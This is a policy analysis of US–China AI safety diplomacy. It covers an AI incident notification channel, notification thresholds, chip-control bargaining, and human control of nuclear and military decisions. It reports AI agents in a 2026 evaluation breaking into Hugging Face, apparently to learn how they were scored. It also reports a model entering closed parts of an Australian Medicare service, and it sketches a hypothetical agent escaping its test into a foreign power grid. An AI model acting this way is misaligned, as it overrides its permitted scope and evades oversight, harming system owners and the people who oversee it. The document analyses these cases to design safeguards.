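The review is already dated. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the analysis relied heavily on the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. On the Chinese side, Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages, and military use was not one of their eight risk categories. They also warn that the topics with the most common ground may not be the most valuable to discuss.

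The policy version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), assigns topics to different kinds of talks. Governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and the spread of AI to non-state actors. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and adversarial testing, industry groups would work on labeling AI-generated content, and Track II meetings would explore newer ideas. Overlap on the governments' topics was only moderate, but standards bodies and companies could hardly handle them instead.

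Kimmel's 2026 poll covered seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six participants in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

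- AI that could enable chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Thirteen people are too few for a precise ranking. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. The officials had all served on the American side, though feasibility depends just as much on Beijing. Some of the twelve topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' work, so the two studies are not fully independent.

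The gap between the groups is still informative, because the former officials have seen agreements with China collapse, while the Track II participants know more about current AI safety work. The former officials may be too pessimistic because they remember failures in other fields, but they also know how good proposals fare when several ministries have to approve them.

Three of the four leading topics are mainly about third parties. Cooperation on them could prevent a catastrophe without either government learning much about the other's forces or plans. Nuclear risk is the exception, and it was also one of the two topics that former officials thought feasible. Its score may partly reflect the statement Biden and Xi had already agreed on it. Even so, a drafter whose priority is crisis stability has more reason to start there than with the other three.

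### Who sits at the table

Most American accounts of the Geneva talks in May 2024 blame a mismatch between the delegations. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

Sun judges the meeting more favorably, calling it a "cautious but meaningful step" and noting that the leaders' understanding on nuclear weapons followed in November. Nobody has shown that the Geneva talks led to that understanding, but they may have been more useful as diplomacy than as a technical exchange.

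The usual remedy is for both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. China is rumored to be considering sending Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, and MacCarthy and Schonander worry that this would make the first meeting too political. But Chan thinks approval from top leaders matters a great deal in China. Experts without it might have an excellent discussion and then be unable to act on it.

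Matching delegations is also hard when neither government has a clear counterpart to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists nine Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, from the internet regulator to the military, and finds none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It finds that responsibilities are divided in the US too. R Street objects that the US Treasury, which has taken a leading role, should not be setting technical norms. Kimmel suggests asking companies and scientists for public comments before the talks, as Washington did for its trade board with China.

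McGuire believes Beijing sent diplomats in 2024 because it mainly wanted to discuss chips. If so, changing who attends won't solve the problem, but exchanging agendas and attendee lists a few weeks ahead would at least reveal it. If one side's list includes nobody who has tested a model, the other should prepare for a political meeting.

### Trading chips for safety

Beijing's complaints at Geneva about chip controls suggest an obvious bargain in which Washington eases the controls and Beijing promises stronger safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider it, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He argues that the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI, so Washington need not rule out easing them. But Singer, Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy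 and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the dialogue.

Sheehan's reason for keeping chips out of the dialogue is that safety work needs sustained effort, which a government won't make if it sees the work as a concession to a rival. Beijing already has its own reasons to test for any risk it thinks is serious. For other risks, offering chips will mostly produce the appearance of testing. This seems right for measures that serve each country's own interests, but a government will want something in return for accepting limits that would really hold it back. Keeping chips out of the dialogue therefore also restricts it to modest measures.

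There is less agreement about what to do with the controls in the meantime. The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supports tighter controls. It argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and governments will hesitate to regulate. Triolo replies that publicly attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

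The governments gave themselves more to bargain with in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public.

A month later, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new chip restrictions. Xiao had advised against this kind of timing in September. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the new rules require licenses for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centers anywhere in the world also need a license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from such chips. China's Foreign Ministry called this "economic coercion", and its Commerce Ministry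 warned of countermeasures.

The leaders met anyway and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on military AI. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they did not settle the dispute over chips or reach any new agreement on advanced technology. So the leaders could make some progress on military AI despite the chip dispute, at least on this occasion. The new rules may still have disrupted the technical dialogue, whose November session remains unconfirmed.

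The separation is not secure in Washington either. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio favored broader limits on chips while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a softer approach. Some supporters of a tough policy feared that Trump would use the new restrictions to bargain.

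Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics, show the risk of tying safety to trade. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited by IANS, US imports of the rare earths that China restricted in April 2025 averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before the restrictions. They averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, even though a trade truce was in force for most of that time. If Beijing promised safety measures in exchange for chips, a similar shortfall in chip deliveries would give it a reason to stop those measures.

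Export controls can also directly hinder cooperation. Test software or a model built for evaluation might need a license from either country, so a drafter planning an exchange should settle exemptions in advance.

### Words and motives

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either safety or security. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue noted that it does not correspond exactly to the American idea of AI security, which centers on weapons, cyber operations and loss of control. Kimmel cites Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official might also mean protecting domestic technology from foreign threats.

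This problem is easy to miss during drafting because both delegations approve the sentence, and their disagreement appears only when an incident occurs. Glossaries such as those from Brookings and Tsinghua help, but the scenario exercises that Xiao recommends would be a better test. The organizers could give both delegations the same ten imaginary events, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network or a chatbot spreading banned political material, and ask each separately which ones the draft covers. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

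The 2015 cyber-theft accord had a different weakness in that it defined violations by intent. During Xi's state visit that year, the two countries agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies". The accord still allowed ordinary espionage, so an investigator who traced a theft of aircraft designs to Chinese hackers would have to show that they wanted the designs for a company and not for the air force. Kimmel calls the accord short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

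The accord may have helped. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies around the time the two governments signed it, though the decline had begun earlier, in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. Even if the accord helped for a while, it gave the two governments no agreed way to resolve such accusations.

A drafter can avoid the same problem by writing promises about acts the other side can observe. It is easier to tell whether a government attended a meeting or answered a message than why it copied a file. Xiao's "negative lists" of cyber activities would work better if they named protected targets, such as hospitals, than if they banned attacks with a hostile purpose. Investigators would still have to work out who was responsible, but they would not have to prove a motive.

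### Political shocks

An unrelated dispute can halt even a well-drafted measure, making contact harder when misunderstanding is most dangerous. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change. Kimmel cites similar breakdowns after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

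Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that dialogues can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. One of their precedents is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The precedent is mixed, because China canceled those meetings too after Pelosi's visit. The agreement made the talks easier to restart, but they did not resume until April 2024.

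The National Committee's dialogue recommended contact points that could survive changes of government, and talks on loss of control free of bilateral pressure. Private experts can sometimes keep meeting when officials stop, but they cannot warn a military command or speak for a president. The governments could therefore agree in advance that suspending their dialogue would not suspend the incident channel. Either could still break that agreement, but it would have to close the channel openly instead of letting it lapse with the dialogue.

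## Setting up notification of AI incidents

The two governments have agreed to create the incident channel, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work. Bessent proposed it on Washington's behalf to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026. The proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), and left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week the two presidents had agreed to a channel.

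In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting have not provided these details.

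| Design question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which events count | "SI incidents" in Washington's text, "AI incidents" in Beijing's |
| How serious they must be | "Serious", in Bessent's words, with no threshold |
| Who sends and receives | Nothing |
| What a message contains | Nothing |
| How fast it must go | Bessent expects prompt notice, with no deadline |
| Whether the recipient must reply | Nothing |

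Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the arrangement as a voluntary confidence-building measure and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. Its success will therefore depend mostly on its wording and on the working habits of the people at each end.

### What counts as an incident

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two proposals that would fill many of the gaps. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes a light notification line that would carry messages without imposing enforceable commitments. Only the two countries would take part, through civilian agencies, and they would use the line regularly between emergencies to keep it working. Both governments would formally recognize the line and could expand it later.

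Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, with four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and the civilian side. Godek and Elmgren adapt this structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, and the governments would introduce it in phases. The dialogue would complement the communication line that Elmgren and Koh propose, because it would help the people at each end learn what the other side's messages mean.

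Elmgren and Koh would limit AI incidents to discrete events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count, because it does not require an urgent response. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by either government through other channels. That leaves dangers the two countries share: misuse by criminals or terrorists, malfunctions, loss of control, theft of a model by a third party, and accidental effects across a border.

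Excluding hostile acts makes sense for a technical line, but the exclusion is hard to apply in the first hours after an intrusion, when nobody knows whether a government was behind it. A draft should let both sides use the channel until they know, then move the matter elsewhere. Otherwise the recipient could refuse a notice by declaring the incident hostile, even though the notice might have persuaded it otherwise.

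### The threshold

Two events in 2026 show how much depends on the threshold drafters set for notification. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an autonomous swarm of 700 agents. A report by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

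In the other event, a month earlier, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September.

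Neither event clearly endangered life or property on a scale that required an urgent response, so under Elmgren and Koh's definition, a government could have kept quiet about both. But if the statistics service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have found an American company's software inside a government system, with no explanation, and could reasonably have suspected espionage.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a more detailed threshold. They wrote it for international coordination in general, but it would suit a line between two countries. An official works through eight criteria in order:

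1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Does an existing exemption apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
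5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe?
6. Does containing it take more than one country?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". If the answer to the third question is yes, the result is "escalate" at once, even if nobody has been harmed. Severe harm that spreads across borders is also escalated, while a near miss usually leads to an alert.

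Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for a second would waste time in which others could act. Gomez and colleagues find that AI laws mostly lack such triggers. California's SB 53, for example, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may never learn of that harm, because the stolen model would be running on someone else's computers.

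The Hugging Face break-in would probably have called for escalation under this test, and the Medicare breach for at least an alert. The test depends heavily on what "losing control" means. A company that can switch an agent off as soon as it notices a problem might argue that it never lost control of the agent and only lost track of what it was doing.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. But the researchers had designed the criteria and chosen the cases themselves, so the results are little evidence of how tired officials with incomplete information would apply them. One discarded case involved military targeting, which fell under existing legal exemptions. A US–China channel that copied those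 exemptions would miss some of the incidents most likely to start a conflict.

A simpler rule could follow the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes as a model for AI. The agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The drafters cared about what the other side might think as well as about the damage. An equivalent rule for AI would require each government to notify the other whenever an AI system has done something the other could mistake for a deliberate act. For example, a government would have to report an AI agent that entered a foreign power company's network, even if the agent changed nothing there.

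A threshold this low could bury the recipient in messages. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers to govern when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case. They draw on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. A drafter could fill in three tiers along these lines (the examples and deadlines are illustrations):

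| Tier | Example | First message | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Lessons from an accident that is already public | At a regular meeting | None required |
| Notice | An agent breaks out of a test at home, and companies in the other country use the same model | Within two days | Acknowledgment |
| Urgent | An agent enters a utility, bank or military network in the other country | Within two hours of the government learning of it | Acknowledgment within an hour |

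### Who sends and who receives

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The State Department already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a round-the-clock link with Moscow created under a 1987 agreement. That center has a State Department director and a military deputy. An AI version could take its deputy from CAISI.

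On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models and has technical knowledge that the diplomats lack. The Cyberspace Administration is also close to senior leaders and might take the lead. They hope it could pass messages to technical experts without going up the political chain first.

These are sensible pairings, but the most visible figures in the dialogue so far, Bessent and He Lifeng, are economic officials. If they end up responsible for the channel, they will need a duty officer who can reach a technical expert at any hour.

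The choice between civilian and military hosts is harder. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He worries that one country's automated cyber defense system might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate. A message to a civilian agency won't help if the officers considering retaliation never see it. The two governments could keep the civilian line and require each host to forward urgent notices to its military command within minutes. They could also name AI incidents in their planned memorandum on military crisis communication.

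Neither host can report an incident it doesn't know about. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that the nuclear centers share information about governments' own actions, whereas private companies run the most advanced AI systems. The US government mostly relies on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily, and some of the year's break-ins became known only because companies did so. She argues that a channel is pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable.

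Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but don't want to wait for it to improve, because negotiating a channel takes time too. They are right that the two countries can work on both at once. But if a company takes three months to tell any government, a channel to Beijing that takes an hour is little better than one that takes a day. Washington could, without China's agreement, require companies to report such intrusions within hours.

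### What to put in the message

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and keep out intelligence, policy disputes and arguments about blame. They point to existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, for a shared vocabulary. The nuclear centers use short messages in fixed formats. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on a format would itself make both governments work through technical and organizational questions.

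An urgent first message could be limited to six items:

- when the AI system acted, and whether it is still running
- which of the recipient's systems it reached, as far as the sender knows
- whether the sender believes the action was accidental, unauthorized or still unexplained
- how the recipient can recognize the intruder in its own records
- whom to contact
- when the next message will come

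The third item is close to what Jiang wants a hotline to convey, and the ban on discussing blame should not cover it. "This was our company's agent, and nobody ordered it to do this" may be the most useful message the channel ever carries. Drafters should therefore distinguish admitting responsibility, which the channel must allow, from accusing the other side, which should be done elsewhere.

The recipient also needs a way to ask questions. Bessent has described each side reporting incidents that involve its own models, but the victim of an intrusion often notices it first. The 1971 agreement allowed either side to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. An AI version could let a government send details of an intrusion and ask whether the other side recognizes them.

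### How fast, and what follows

The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the US and Chinese militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. That may be adequate for a planned conversation between defense chiefs, but after a new intrusion, both governments would have formed their own conclusions about it before the call took place.

Faster notifications are less accurate, because in the first hours a company may not know how far its agent went. But a government that waits for a full account will probably send it too late. It is better to send a partial message and correct it later, provided the agreement states that the first version may be wrong. Otherwise each correction will look like evidence that the first message was a lie.

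A hotline staffed by people cannot keep up with two automated systems exchanging cyberattacks within seconds. But a notification can still influence what leaders do afterwards, when they decide whether to treat the exchange as a battle or an accident.

A voluntary channel leaves open whether the recipient has to answer. Beijing might resist a requirement to reply in substance, and a reply drafted under a deadline might be worthless. A requirement to acknowledge receipt would be much less demanding. The duty officer would confirm that the message had arrived and say who was reading it, without commenting on the incident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, wants the two sides to agree on contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures in advance. Those procedures could include standing permission for duty officers to acknowledge messages.

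### Why earlier calls went unanswered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing of 1999 and the mid-air collision of 2001. China left the military line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that had drifted across the United States.

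The record does include one apparent success. Before the 2020 election, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl warns that most crisis communications are classified, so there may have been other successes that outsiders never heard about.

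One explanation for the silence is bureaucratic. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Junior officers have little freedom to answer on their own.

Another explanation is that Beijing stays silent to send a message. Elmgren and Koh describe the dormant military line in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure, alongside the military talks that Beijing canceled. After the balloon incident, China's Defense Ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing may also find uncertainty useful, because an American commander who can't rely on a phone call to smooth over an accident may stay further from the Chinese coast.

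Freeman's account explains a delay of days better than one of months, so the long silence after August 2022 looks more like a political choice. The failures of 1999 and 2001 fit either account, since both events were sudden and caused public anger in China. The 2020 call worked, but the fear had been building for some time, and the Chinese side had its own reason to want reassurance.

If bureaucracy is the main problem, better procedures could help, such as giving the duty officer standing permission to acknowledge a notice. But if silence is a form of protest, Beijing could stop answering an AI line too. Routine use might discourage this, because China would lose information it had come to rely on.

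Whichever explanation is right, a written notice has an advantage over a phone call. A call only works if someone answers, but an analyst can read a written message even if their government has decided not to reply. In 1999 Washington needed to explain an accident, and a one-way message might have been enough to deliver the explanation, though Beijing might not have believed it.

### An intrusion, hour by hour

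Suppose an American lab is testing an agent's hacking ability during a tense week over Taiwan, and the agent leaves its test environment and enters a Chinese power company's network. The lab might tell nobody outside its own organization, or it might be required to inform CAISI immediately, with a working US–China notification channel in place.

| Hour | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the power company's network. Nobody notices. | The same. |
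| 4 | Company engineers find an intruder and trace it to servers in the United States. | The same. |
| 6 | The lab discovers what happened and shuts the agent down. Its lawyers begin a review. | The lab shuts the agent down and calls CAISI. |
| 8 | Analysts in Beijing see the intruder go quiet, as a hacker might after planting a way back in. | The State Department sends a first message with the times of the intrusion and the accounts the agent used. A duty officer in Beijing acknowledges it. |
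| 12 | Senior officials meet. Most assume that Washington ordered the intrusion, and some want to answer in kind. | Senior officials meet with the message in front of them. The power company's records match it. Some still suspect a trick. |
| 24 | Chinese hackers enter an American power company. Washington, which knows nothing of the first intrusion, sees an unprovoked attack. | The power company has closed the accounts and found no others. Beijing protests in public and demands a full explanation. |
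| 72 | The lab finally informs Washington. The truth now sounds like an excuse. | Experts from both countries begin a review. |

Shutting the agent down was the responsible choice in both versions, but without a message, the shutdown made the intrusion look more professional. The notice helps because it arrives before the meeting at hour 12 and contains details the power company can check itself. A bare assurance that the intrusion was an accident would have helped much less.

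This example assumes favorable conditions. The agent caused no blackout, the lab found it within hours, and Beijing's duty officer passed the message to the decision-makers. If the message had stopped at the Cyberspace Administration, the right-hand column would look much like the left. If the lab's delay had been as long as the Australian government's wait, Washington would have heard at about hour 2,000. If hospitals had lost power and patients had died, an honest notice might not have prevented retaliation.

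### Objections

Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks a notification mechanism would be easy to set up but questions whether the two sides would use it effectively. A channel might also make both governments feel safer than they are, because officials may take a lack of notifications as good news when a lab may simply not have noticed its own accident.

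A notification agreement could also make an unreported accident look deliberate. Suppose the United States promptly reports nine accidents but not a tenth, because the company involved never told the government. Beijing may conclude that the tenth was deliberate, since the United States normally reports accidents. The agreement should say that a missing notice is not evidence of anything, but people will draw conclusions from it anyway. Requiring companies to report accidents to their government would be better protection.

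Notices can reveal weaknesses. A description of how an agent broke into one system might help the recipient break into others, and news that a third party has stolen a model might prompt a rival's intelligence service to look for a copy. American officials will worry about this, having accused six Chinese firms in September of copying the output of American models, a charge China rejected. Senders can reduce the risk by describing what the agent did to the recipient's systems and withholding the method until the owners of the vulnerable software have fixed it. Notices about stolen models are harder to make safe, and the sender may be able to say little more than that a dangerous system is out of its developer's control.

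The most serious worry is that a government could attack and then report an accident. The message format provides some protection by requiring the sender to identify the accounts its hackers are using. The victim can then close them, so a real attacker would lose the access it had worked to gain. Repeated claims of accidents against the same kind of target would also soon stop being believable. An attacker could still give up one intrusion to distract from another, or use the confusion to gain a few hours. A notice should therefore never oblige the recipient to relax its defenses or delay repairs, and the recipient should search for other intruders even if the details in the notice prove accurate.

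If the recipient behaves this way, an attacker gains little from a false notice, while a true one could prevent a disastrous mistake. The channel is therefore still worth having, though the objections are good reasons to design it carefully.

### Crisis stability and the arms race

The channel could change a government's belief about whether the other government ordered an intrusion. It works within hours, so its main value is for crisis stability, especially when an AI agent enters a system connected to the military. Al-Sayed notes that nuclear command systems can be entangled with other networks, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests a possible nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A leader who mistakes a stray agent for the start of a war might feel pressure to act before losing the ability to do so. A notice that the leader can check would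 ease that pressure, but only if the company reports the incident and the message reaches the right officials in time.

A promise to notify is hard to enforce, because a government can break it by staying silent and the victim may never discover who was responsible. Staying silent mostly saves a company from embarrassment and a government from a protest. Weak enforcement matters less here than in an arms treaty, because the other side gives up no weapon in return and each government benefits when its accidents are recognized as accidents.

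The channel would barely improve arms-race stability. Harjani expects little change in how hard the two countries compete, and Lonergan notes that the arrangement would neither restrain innovation nor alter the balance of AI power. The channel could even intensify the race slightly. If the United States used it to admit that an American test agent had got through a Chinese utility's defenses, planners in Beijing would also learn how capable American agents had become, and some of them would ask for a larger budget.

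## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and other major military decisions

A human control pledge is meant to keep AI systems from making certain decisions at all, whereas an incident channel is for explaining what a system has already done. The United States and China have one such pledge in writing, from the Lima summit of November 2024. They may have made a second, broader one in Shenzhen in November 2026, but only Bessent has described it in detail.

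### The Lima statement

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced this, so it is better established than the Shenzhen understanding. But the commitment is only one sentence long, and it doesn't define "human control" or what counts as part of the decision.

Specialists already describe the pledge differently. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as a commitment that humans will always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". Sun's version is much broader, since control could include year-round storage, maintenance and targeting as well as the few minutes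 in which a president makes a final decision. If the two governments disagreed about whether the use of an AI system violated the pledge, each could cite a reasonable interpretation.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

According to AsiaOne, Bessent gave more than one version of the Shenzhen understanding in a single CNBC interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

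The differences between these versions would matter in an agreement. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid this, while a rule about "major" actions would probably allow it. "Launched" covers only the start of an operation, so a general could approve an air campaign and then let software choose the targets. "Involved" is weaker than the Lima statement's "control" because it includes an officer watching a screen or the technician who switched the system on.

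Until the governments publish something better, outsiders have only Bessent's words from a television interview, and it would be unfair to read them as if lawyers had negotiated them. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

No known Chinese statement up to 5 December 2026 confirms it. The nearest is Xi's call in Shenzhen to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which Xinhua reported without mentioning the military. Xi had used much the same phrase at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so it looks like a standing position rather than a response to anything Trump offered. Keeping AI under human control is also different from having a human make each decision. A commander who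 sets an air defense battery to fire by itself, and can switch it off at any time, has the AI under human control even though no human decides on each shot.

Trump's description was looser than Bessent's. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, he told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together. Sputnik's short report does not mention military decisions. In the joint declaration they issued in Shenzhen, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

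American drafters should treat the understanding as something China has yet to put in writing. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House listed agreements on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programs that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Bessent may well have reported the Shenzhen conversation accurately, and Beijing may prefer not to publicize it.

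### The three parts of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that warns of an attack, informs leaders and carries their orders. The American network includes more than 200 programs. Dividing the work into three parts helps with drafting.

| Part | What happens there | What AI might do | Does the Lima wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors detect a launch, and officers judge whether it is an attack | Combine satellite and radar data; rate the threat | No |
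| Decision support | Staff tell leaders what is happening and what they could do | Predict the rival's next move; rank the options | No |
| Launch orders | Leaders choose, and the network carries a verified order to the crews | Issue the order, or check and route it | Yes for the choice; unclear for the rest |

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the gap in the first row matters. On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust.

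Petrov's job was to judge a warning and report it to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch weapons. A government could give his job to software without violating the wording of the Lima pledge.

The gap is just as wide in decision support. Suppose a president consults an AI system that rates an attack as almost certainly under way, predicts that waiting will mean losing most of the country's missiles, and lists three options that all involve firing. If the president picks one, a human has made the decision, but the system's output has determined most of it.

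The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop at which 30 specialists discussed where AI would be most dangerous. They worried least about maintenance and logistics, and most about planning, targeting and decision support. They also considered early warning one of the safer uses, as long as older, rule-based AI only combined streams of data, as it already does in the United States. They were more concerned about generative AI, which produces new text or images.

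AI seems safer where people have time to check its output and real data to check it against. That counts against treating its use in nuclear attack warning as low-risk, because there is little real data on nuclear attacks and an officer who receives a warning has only minutes to check it.

### What the wording has to settle

A drafter who wants to close these gaps has four choices to make.

A pledge could cover only the order to fire, or also the steps that lead up to it, such as declaring that an attack is under way or raising the alert level of missile forces. The United States used the broader wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and decision support, which the Lima statement leaves out. Beijing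 might object that such a broad pledge invites questions about how its own system works.

An approval rule stops a system from acting until a person authorizes it, while a veto rule lets the system act unless a person stops it. The two look alike when everything works, but if a cable fails or the officer faints, a system that needs approval does nothing and one subject only to a veto fires. Only an approval rule makes sense for nuclear weapons. A ship defending itself against missiles may have time only for a veto, and even that may be of little use. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

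A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. An agreement can't guarantee a leader an hour to think, but it can rule out any arrangement that treats a missed deadline as consent.

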